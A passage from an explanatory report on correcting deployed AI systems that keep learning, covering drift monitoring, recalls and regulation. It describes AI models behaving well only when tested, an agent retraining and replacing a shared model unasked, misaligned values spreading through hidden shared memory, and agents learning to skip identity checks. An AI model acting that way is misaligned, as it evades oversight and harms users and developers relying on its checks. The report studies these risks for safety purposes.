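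Limiting when or where a car drives works even if the cause of a mistake has been misdiagnosed. For example, a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo also set limits after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that by April 20, 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in all affected cars, while the remedy was still in development. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes an even faster limit, in which emergency officials can send a request that directs a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

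Customers, however, lose a service that worked properly most of the time. The phone company could make the same trade-off by blocking its agent from giving out any addresses and passing those requests to staff until it repairs the look-up tool.

A correction that reaches every car may still not work. Waymo updated the software on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, because they were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the work was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

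*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. It also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is some evidence of later improvement, but citations may miss violations because someone has to see each one and issue a citation.

### Matching the correction to the fault

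Stored memory is well suited to missing facts and local rules. If the phone company's agent sends customers to a depot that has closed, a note in memory can correct the mistake within minutes, and staff can edit the note when the depot reopens. Training the closure into the weights would take much longer, and the depot might reopen before the new version was ready.

When the fault comes from an instruction, staff should change the instruction. If the system prompt contains a rule to resolve every query without involving staff, adding the note "ask staff when unsure" only gives the model two conflicting rules. Grok's discarded instructions were this kind of fault.

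Correcting a general disposition usually requires training. An agent that believes any caller who claims to be a customer's husband will probably also believe one who claims to be her brother or lawyer, and a prompt that lists such claims will always omit some. Instructions and filters are still worth adding while the developer trains the next version, as with Codex. They become a problem if the operator treats them as a complete fix, because the model still has the disposition when someone uses it without them.

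One mistake can need correcting at several levels. An agent may leak an address because the look-up tool returns too many records, the prompt emphasizes speed and the model accepts callers' claims too easily. Fixing the tool would stop this leak fastest, but the agent might still accept callers' claims too easily when they ask for a refund.

A concealed fault may trigger no correction. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and the people it harms in real use don't know what happened, s is close to zero and the expected harm before the first report has no useful upper limit. Even a developer that can ship new weights in five hours can't correct the fault until somebody goes looking for it.

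### What nobody can take back

Waymo can update every affected car because it owns them all, so it has no other owners to notify. A company that serves a model from its own computers has similar control over the model. But a developer that lets people download the weights can only publish a better version and ask them to switch.

Suppose that in the invented example, 20% of the 1,000 harmful replies a day come from downloaded copies. A perfect correction on the developer's own servers still leaves 200 a day, or 18,000 over the next 90 days. Some owners will switch to the new version, but people who downloaded the model because of the fault have a reason to keep the old one. Others may have trained the old weights further for their own products, and they would have to repeat that training on the corrected model before their customers benefited.

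Copied memories raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company exported notes from a shared store last month, a bad lesson in those notes stays in the company's files even after it is deleted from the store. An operator who records every copy can at least warn the people who have one about the mistake.

Harm in the world is the hardest to reverse. xAI deleted Grok's offensive posts, but other people had already made "MechaHitler" into a meme. According to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme. Although xAI had removed the cause of the original posts, their traces on the web led a newer model into a related mistake. xAI adjusted the prompts for that mistake too, but this only changes what Grok does with the meme, which remains online.

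### When the first mistake costs too much

Trial and error works well when each mistake does little harm and is easy to notice, and when the developer can fix the cause before many more follow, as with a misdirected parcel. It works badly for a mistake like a model helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, because a faster fix reduces the number of repeat disasters but can't help the people already killed.

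A developer can still learn in time if a serious accident usually comes after minor ones. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes many times without hitting anyone, and each case was a warning. Suppose that 1% of such mistakes end in disaster, and the rest are near misses that the developer notices with probability s. The chance that it notices a near miss before the first disaster is

0.99s / (0.99s + 0.01)

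If the developer notices half of the near misses, this is 98%, and if it notices one in a hundred, this is about 50%. Both figures are too optimistic about safety because they assume that the first warning leads to a repair that works, and Waymo's first warnings in April did not lead to one. Some disasters may also come without near misses, or the model may hide the near misses.

If s, the chance that a harmful reply is reported, stays the same, releasing a system to a few users first produces the same expected number of harmful replies before the first report, only more slowly. A small trial is safer mainly because less harm accumulates during the repair and because staff may be able to watch it closely enough to raise s. If even one mistake would be unacceptable, the developer or operator has to make it impossible in advance or require a person to approve the action.

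A leaked address can belong in that category. Most callers who are given someone else's address will ignore it, but a caller may be looking for a former partner who moved to get away from them. The phone company should therefore restrict the look-up tool to the logged-in customer's record before the agent takes its first call.

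## What safety tests show once a system changes after release

Restricting the look-up tool prevents one kind of leak, but the phone company's agent still has to refuse some requests by itself, such as when a caller asks to change somebody else's contract. Suppose the company finds in tests before launch that the agent refuses 98% of such requests. The company will probably rely on that figure for months, assuming that the system it tested is the one its customers use.

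A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how safety testing assumes that a model stays the same after release. A government institute tests a model M and writes a report, and then M goes into use. The report describes what people use only if M hasn't changed since the tests. If M learns from its users, it soon becomes M′ and then M″, and the report goes out of date. The post makes this argument only about changes to the weights, but other changes can have the same effect.

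In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use a more general notation. A system gives the reply y to an input x with probability p(y | z, x), where z is its internal state, which consists of the weights, the memories, the conversation so far and anything else it carries forward. A test before release measures p(y | z₀, x), where z₀ is the state at release. A frozen system stays at z₀ for every user. Otherwise, z changes over time and differs between users, so the same request can get a different reply.

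Much of z can change while the weights stay the same. If the agent has 5,000 notes and loads 20 into each chat, there are more than 10⁵⁵ possible selections, and a launch test with an empty memory covers none of them. Even harmless notes can weaken refusals, as happened in the experiments on stored memory. A weekly rewrite of the system prompt, like LinkedIn's, replaces the instructions the agent had when it passed its tests. A new tool can make an old fault more harmful. An agent that wrongly agrees to change a contract does little damage until it has a tool to make the change. A weight update can alter replies to requests that nobody thought to retest.

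Two companies that rent the same checkpoint may therefore have quite different agents after six months, even if the developer has released nothing new. For this reason, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing the configuration people use, including its memory settings, instructions and access to information. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the released version, so monitors may also miss faults that the system develops later.

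The launch test is still good evidence about the first weeks, and about anything the changes can't affect, such as a limit in a tool's code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. The phone company could name in its report the checkpoint, prompt version, tools and memory it tested, and list the changes that would require a new test.

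### How safety training loses the last word

Developers can usually do safety training and testing last, before they freeze the weights, so that no later training overwrites the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series by researchers at Aether, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. Customers' tasks become a further stage of training, in which the system learns to do its job well, whether or not that keeps it safe.

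There is some evidence that ordinary training can weaken a model's safety. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a review, cites the TRACE benchmark, on which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened both its safety and its ability to follow instructions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether it helps to instil values from the start of pre-training. The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate on a jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and instilling values early gave no clear protection. On two tests of the models' values, all the models got worse, but those given values from the start still scored best.

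Filtering the training data also becomes less useful. Moonshot removed cyberattack material before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an agent that learns during use could pick up the same knowledge from its work. A filter on what the agent reads would catch some of this material, though a malicious user could spread it over many sessions. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a second filter can check that text.

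A developer loses the chance to block a faulty update only if updates go live without a check. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor tests each new Composer checkpoint before customers get it, so Cursor can still block any fault its tests cover. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a maintenance agent, without being asked, retrained and replaced a model it shared with other services. In the experiments, such a change removed a refusal for every service that used the model.

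### Three ways an agent's goals might change

A change in goals would be more serious than a lower refusal rate on one kind of request, because it could alter behaviour in many situations, including ones nobody tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how goals could change through uncurated experience, reflection and spread between copies.

Uncurated experience is the route with the most evidence. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad habits, but it can't choose its customers' tasks. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. In a scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, users object to a refusal, most of them for a legitimate reason, and a model that learns from their satisfaction starts to give in. In the same way, the phone company's agent could learn from ratings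 to drop its identity check.

Composer's broken tool calls show that a model can learn a narrow trick from live use. Training by developers has also had wider side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, and models that became misaligned in many areas after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs. When training used preferences between outputs, a trait called "bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only minimally. The paper found no growth when training used synthetic documents. Given these cases, unplanned changes in behaviour are likely, but in none of them did ordinary customer work give a deployed model a new general goal.

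An agent might also change its goals by reasoning about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. The phone company's agent has instructions to protect customers' data and to keep customers satisfied, which can conflict. It might conclude that data protection matters only because leaks upset people, and save this as a principle. It would then have no reason to protect the data of a customer who would never find out about a leak. Without memory, the conclusion would disappear at the end of the chat.

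Developers may encourage such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the document's values after careful reflection. But *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, takes seriously two reasons why reflection might not change an agent's goals: agents may reflect only on how to achieve their goals, or they may examine the goals and keep them because training gave them good ones. The essay proposes training a model with different goals for different contexts, then putting it in a situation that calls for all of them and observing which ones it keeps. It lists this experiment as future work, so goal change through reflection remains a conjecture.

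Spread between copies is the most speculative route. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and sometimes writes a note about this in a shared memory that people can't read. Later copies find the note, and some add to it. Most values give an agent no reason to do this, but a wish for long-term influence does, so Mallen expects such values to spread more easily than others.

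As with an infection, whether notes die out or keep spreading depends on how many new notes each one leads to. If ten notes lead to nine new ones on average, a single note leads to about ten in total, including itself, before the spread stops (1/(1 − 0.9)). If ten lead to eleven, the number can keep growing. Redwood Research suggests giving groups of agents separate memories and periodically deleting old entries. Both would reduce the number of new notes per note, but agents would also lose useful lessons.

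Mallen called this risk "currently speculative" in 2025, though researchers have observed some parts of it. In the simulated bank, one model's notes helped another. Some chatbot users have also passed on prompts that lead other people's chatbots to adopt the same persona, but in that case people did the copying. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expected selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter argued that if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, use is very unlikely to produce them, but admitted that this argument is weaker for a developer that works hard to prevent such values during training and does nothing afterwards.

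### What becomes easier to inspect and correct

Continual learning can also help with safety. If an agent saves "data protection matters because leaks upset people" as text, a reviewer may find the sentence before it causes harm. The same conclusion in the weights would be visible only in behaviour. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore favours agents like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps its memories in plain text and has to make an explicit tool call to write one. The essay also predicts that early choices will last, because developers who build their debugging tools around readable memories will find it hard to give them up. One disadvantage of keeping everything an agent has learned in text files is that anyone who copies the files also copies what it learned.

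Developers could also correct faults sooner. A company that already updates its model every day can respond to a newly discovered fault with training that evening, instead of waiting for the next model generation. But it isn't clear whether a method that teaches skills well during use will teach safe behaviour equally well.

Some designs also limit how far a system can move from its tested state. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates "unbounded" if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that passed the tests. The paper predicts that companies will keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots to the public, unless competitors offer more capable unbounded agents. Under this arrangement, a company's own staff would work with untested systems.

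Limiting the size of an update doesn't necessarily limit its effect. A nine-word note, "skip the identity check when a caller sounds upset", can disable a safeguard, so a useful limit has to apply to the system's behaviour.

### A drift limit that triggers a retest

Suppose the phone company's launch test contained 1,000 requests to change somebody else's contract, and the agent refused 980. The company decides to rerun its full set of safety tests if the refusal rate falls by more than one percentage point. Every week it repeats the short test on a copy of the live system, with the current prompt, tools and memory. In week 12, the agent refuses 950 of 1,000 requests.

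The rate has fallen from p₀ = 98% to p₁ = 95%. With n₀ and n₁ requests in the two tests, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true fall is

(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

This gives a fall of 3.0 ± 1.6 percentage points, or between 1.4 and 4.6. The whole interval lies above one point, so the company stops the agent from saving new notes, returns to the last version that passed and starts the full tests. If the weekly test had contained only 200 requests and the agent had refused 190, the measured fall would have been the same, but the interval would have run from −0.1 to 6.1 and triggered no action.

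Under this rule, the agent stays in use until there is good evidence that it has drifted too far. A stricter company could retest unless the whole interval was below one point. Even if the measured rate hadn't changed, it would then need more than 1,500 requests in each test to avoid a retest.

Repeated checks produce false alarms. If each weekly check had an independent 5% chance of one, a company would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common way of monitoring AI "judges", models that score other models' replies. Rerunning an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

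*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tried out a trigger designed for continuous checking. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the current model's replies will score differently from the original's. The trigger raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 20 units. If the difference is within the agreed tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check the result after every batch of prompts while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

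The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tested their replies for any change in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with at most 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered versions. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The method needs only replies from the original and altered models, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the weights.

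An alarm can still come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a way to monitor a small question-answering model using few human labels. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, slightly earlier than with a standard method. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. After an alarm, the phone company could suspend only contract changes while it investigates and keep the rest of the service running.

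The choice of baseline also affects whether a decline is detected. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance began to fall at the first turn of long conversations, so the data that defined "normal" already included the decline. In one replay, the best alarm caught only 6.7% of the changes. The phone company should compare each week's results with the launch version's, because a steady fall of half a point a week might never trigger a retest if each week were compared only with the one before.

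A stable refusal rate can hide changes too. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. If the agent starts to refuse 15 requests it used to grant and grants 15 it used to refuse, its refusal rate stays at 98%, but D is 3%. Someone can then inspect those 30 requests. D won't reveal a worse answer if the outcome is still an answer. The paper recommends using a fixed set of requests for comparison and a fresh set to catch new problems.

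The weekly test for one agent requires only 1,000 replies, which then have to be scored. A developer with 5,000 business customers, each with its own memory, would need five million replies a week to run the same test for all of them. If an AI judge scores the replies, someone also has to check the judge. *Who Drifted* suggests keeping a set of human-labeled examples and regularly having the current judge rescore them.

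### Logging updates and testing with realistic memories

A log of updates should record what changed, which experience led to the change, who approved it and what the previous version was. This is easy when the update is to text. A developer who updates weights can record the training data and save the checkpoint, but these records don't show what the model learned.

Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, tested an automatic check on edits to skill files. A program turns the old and new versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores whether the difference points towards seeking sensitive data. On 68 edits, it got the direction right 91.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules and 100% for GPT-5.4. The program is faster than GPT-5.4 and, unlike GPT-5.4, always gives the same edit the same score.

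The researchers also ran the check on a live engineering assistant. It gave its highest score when a skill gained substantial new functions for remote access and setting up virtual machines, a sensible change to flag. But they had written the 68 edits to make the trait clearly stronger or weaker, and they scored the text and did not measure what the agents did. A series of harmless-looking notes that makes an agent less likely to refuse would probably pass the check.

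To catch that, developers have to test the agent with its memory loaded. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which simulated users talk to a system over many sessions. At intervals, the evaluators pause the system's learning and run safety tests. The results could also be used to train a monitor to predict how a live system will change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and whether users disagree with the system.

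This would be expensive, and it might miss the changes that matter. Redwood Research points out that evaluators may be able to build a memory as large as a real one, but not recreate the months of events in which each entry influenced the next. Small differences between two memories may also grow. If their effect doubled every ten sessions, it would be about a thousand times as large after 100. A system may also settle into a bad habit that the sandbox never triggers. The simulated service agent that learned to give away refunds was stable for its first 50 rounds, so a 50-round test would have missed the problem.

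Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping a system from accumulating more experience than its evaluators can reliably predict, and pausing or reversing its learning when predictions start to fail. They present this as a research programme and have not tested it as a whole.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reports a smaller version of this test. The researchers froze an agent's memory after 30 of 40 database tasks, then used the last ten to compare the complete memory with a version that lacked one entry, repeating each comparison five times. The phone company could use the same method to find notes that weaken refusals. At ten requests and five repeats per note, checking 5,000 notes would take 250,000 runs, and the tests could still miss notes that do harm only in combination. Testing also has to continue after a repair, when the agent starts learning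 again. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on what happens then.

### Fixed parts, repeated safety training and checks inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes separating "stable" parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" parts that learn. Retraining a whole model does not keep these parts separate. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) therefore calls for running a complete set of regression tests against a frozen baseline after each retraining and keeping the old checkpoint for rollback.

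Engineers already use adapters widely, and a developer who uses one can easily confirm that the main weights are unchanged by comparing digital fingerprints of the file. But as with the extra weights in Google's sleep method, the system may still refuse different requests than it did before, even if that file is unchanged. Rules that software can enforce, such as who may change a contract, belong in code that the agent has no permission to edit.

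Regular character training, which reinforces a model's intended values and personality, could counter drift in the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical schedule in which the updated model gets a little character training each day before it goes back into use, and cites Cursor's update cycle as a similar protocol. But Jackson and colleagues describe Cursor's cycle as frequent training on customers' reactions, with no mention of character training, so Cursor's experience shows only that such a schedule is practical.

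The chemistry experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to testing the idea. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety samples to the 60,000 chemistry samples, an increase of only 5%, the jailbreak success rate returned to about 2% and the models regained most of what they had lost on the tests of values. But this was one round of training on one subject, and a model updated daily would go through 365 rounds a year. A developer would have to measure refusals and values after each round, using tests that it keeps out of the training.

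Checks on a model's internal features could give an earlier warning. If researchers had identified 50 features that together produce a model's refusals, the developer could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change before the model's behaviour changed. Most of the work would be finding the features and confirming what they do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that "we don't have these tools yet", since current methods describe a model that doesn't change. If an agent changes only its memory, the features remain in the weights, so the check would have to measure whether they still become active when a caller asks to change somebody else's contract.

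## Holding developers to account for what they learn and change

Suppose the developer of the phone company's model releases a new version that no longer leaks addresses in tests. The tests can't show whether the developer found the cause of the leak or kept training new versions until one passed.

An overseer therefore needs both the finished model and records of the developer's work. For the leak, these records would include the first complaint and the date someone read it, the versions that failed, any test that staff changed after a failure, and the release decision with the objections to it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well on the tests the company required, and the only warning was in the comments of a few testers.

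### One weekly update under four sets of rules

Dwarkesh Patel points out that many proposals for regulating AI also rely on checks made before release. But a developer might train its model every Sunday on the past week's feedback and deploy the new weights on Monday. The rules that apply depend on what the model is for and where people use it.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants but probably not a phone company's support agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats changes to high-risk systems. Before release, the provider assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance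 or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment, but the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, changes to their algorithm and performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The maker of a hiring tool could plan weekly retraining on new applications, with limits on how far accuracy may fall and how much results may differ between groups. It could then release updates within those limits without a new assessment.

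The provider has a reason to set wide limits, because a broad plan means fewer reassessments. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

Article 15 of the Act deals separately with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. Suppose the hiring tool slightly underrates applicants from one group, so that they get 45% of interviews when they should get half. Recruiters then choose fewer applicants from that group, which leaves fewer successful examples for the next update, and it ranks the group lower. If each update cut the group's share by a tenth, the share would be about 16% after ten weekly updates. The provider has to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, so its plan should compare each update with the version the provider originally assessed.

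These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind the phone company's agent. If the phone company trained the model further, it might become the provider of a new model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a new provider, the company would have duties covering only its modification.

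Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold as a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Weekly updates that each used 0.1% of that computing power would take more than six years to reach the threshold, even if a regulator added them together. But computing power is a poor measure of the effect on safety, since a small amount of training on chemistry texts weakened a model's refusals.

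Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release. It has to update the report if a change undermines its reasons for considering those risks acceptable. If it makes the change deliberately, it has to update the report before releasing the change. It also updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A developer could therefore release about 26 weekly updates between reports if it judged each one harmless.

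The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of advanced models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but a large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides what counts, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. It could choose a threshold that no single weekly update would meet, even if a year of updates changed the model a great deal. Critics could at least read the threshold and object to it. The report must include risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement, but it doesn't have to include rejected versions or changes to the tests.

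The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, in which they describe the changes they intend to make, the data and tests they will use for each, and the effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. A scanner that looks for tumours could get new weights every week if each version passed the agreed tests. This suits medicine because doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a tumour. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant because nobody has a complete list of the requests it should refuse.

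| Rules | Who decides whether an update needs new scrutiny | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a hiring tool | The provider, using limits it set beforehand | Documents, if authorities ask for them |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Updated reports, sent to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | The developer, using a test it has published | A public report, if the developer judges the change substantial |
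| FDA change plan | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | The whole plan, before the first update |

Even a good plan for updating a program can miss harm that the update causes elsewhere. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital program that estimates patients' risk before surgery. Its maker retrains it on newer patients under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. A second program on the ward uses those estimates to set the sensitivity of its alarms. Because the scores now mean something different, its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The maker of the first program may not know that the second exists, so hospitals would need advance notice of each update and would need to test the combined system themselves.

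### The case for regulating the company

All four sets of rules require someone to decide when a changed model is different enough to matter. To keep the whole regime from depending on that decision, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules for any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would cover how the company trains, tests, guards and uses all its models.

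They compare AI developers with banks. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A developer that changes its model every week resembles the bank in this respect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute, the usual way to decide which models to regulate, is becoming a worse measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could outperform many larger ones at coding because it spent longer reasoning about each answer. Continual learning adds another problem, because each update adds to a model's total compute. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any training the developer does later. A model that started at 9.5 × 10²⁵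 and used another 10²⁴ in each weekly update would come under the law at its sixth update, even if that version were no more dangerous than the previous one.

Rules triggered by a dangerous ability would have a worse side effect, because a developer could avoid them by not looking for the ability. A spending threshold doesn't depend on what the developer finds. It also lets regulators examine failures that aren't confined to one model, such as careless handling of secrets or a misaligned model that helps train its successors.

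The proposal would miss companies that do dangerous work cheaply. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it further for $10 million would be far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exclusion of small companies as an advantage, and for now it probably is, but some rules on models or their uses would have to cover the dangerous work it misses. SB 53 already combines the approaches by using computing power to identify the models and revenue above $500 million to identify the companies with the heaviest duties.

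### When users do the teaching

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, describes a different weakness in regulating the leading developers. This approach makes sense while the people who control a model also understand it best, but a model that learns from its users gives part of that control to people who can't test it and may not notice that it has changed. There could also be at least as many versions of the model as users, so rules about a developer's conduct before release would cover less of what matters.

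In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the retrained model for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

Suppose tests with invented clients who differ only in race show no gap in the prices quoted by the original model, a 1% gap after the software company retrained it, and a 9% gap after the agent had used it for a year. Most of the gap developed while the agent was using the model. But the agent has no staff who could run such a test, while the software company could have tested every customer's copy each month and suspended learning when the gap grew.

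Since the agent sold the policies, a court or legislature could reasonably make the agent compensate the clients and let the agent recover most of the money from the software company. The developer would owe a share if it knew that its safeguards wore off with use and didn't warn anyone. If the agent had deliberately taught the tool to discriminate, most of the liability should stay with the agent. Wilf-Townsend notes that users who misuse a tool this way may be hard to catch or unable to pay, which is a reason to keep some responsibility with the companies that made the misuse possible.

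None of this works unless somebody has kept the earlier versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it becomes harder to tell whether original training, later learning or a combination of the two caused an incident. In the example, the 1% and 9% figures exist only if the software company saved a copy at each stage. The law could presume that a company is responsible for changes it failed to record, which would give companies a reason to keep records.

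The EU's rules fit this case awkwardly. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. That seems right for the software company, but an insurance agent who became a provider just by using the tool would have duties that a small office could hardly meet. CERRE raises a similar doubt about systems whose purpose changes through their own behaviour without anyone choosing the change.

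Wilf-Townsend's objection is strong for copies that learn on users' own computers. It is weaker for a service like Cursor's, where customers supply the feedback but the company calculates the rewards and tests every checkpoint. Wilf-Townsend also suggests that regulators could control how developers let their models change. A company-level rule could, for example, forbid developers to sell a learning system unless it has a way to inspect, pause and undo what it learns. Monitoring every customer's copy would catch more faults, but it would also let the developer see much of its customers' business.

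### Reporting near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning those at other airlines.

NASA has run such a system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives fines and licence suspensions for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

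AI developers can learn from one another in the same way. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, but this depended on OpenAI choosing to publish.

SB 53 wouldn't clearly have required a report of that kind. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in during a security test that injures nobody may well fall outside all of these, and a leaked address certainly does, so the law doesn't require reports of most near misses.

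The 15-day limit is also long for a system that changes quickly. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release 72 more before its report was due. Nobody could reproduce the fault unless the report identified the exact version and the developer kept a copy of it.

Several features of the aviation system don't carry over. Pilots usually know about a near miss because they were there, but an AI agent's mistake may have no human witness, so many reports would have to come from developers' automatic checks. Attackers could also use a published jailbreak, whereas a published report of a misread chart doesn't help anyone crash an aircraft. An AI reporting system would therefore have to share some details only with developers until they had corrected the fault.

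Immunity is harder to adapt from aviation, where it protects an individual who made an honest mistake. If it protected AI companies, a company could knowingly skip a safety check, report the result and escape the penalty. It would be better to protect the employee who reports and leave the company liable for its decisions.

A count of incidents is also a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic found break-ins by searching old transcripts, and a company that never searches will have fewer incidents to report. If a thorough search makes a developer look worse, that developer will probably search less thoroughly next time. Regulators should ask how each developer searched and how much its models were used.

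Other commercial incentives favour silence. A company that admits a fault can lose customers, and explaining the cause may reveal training methods that competitors would like to copy. SB 53's fines do little to change this. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The new maximum is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law, though a company could be fined for several violations. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries of incident reports, with company names removed. These could show which kinds of incident are common, but the individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so another developer may not learn enough to check for the same fault.

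### Auditors and board committees

Six developers have promised to let outsiders examine how they manage safety. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should:

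1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't gain access to technical systems in unintended ways
2. have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
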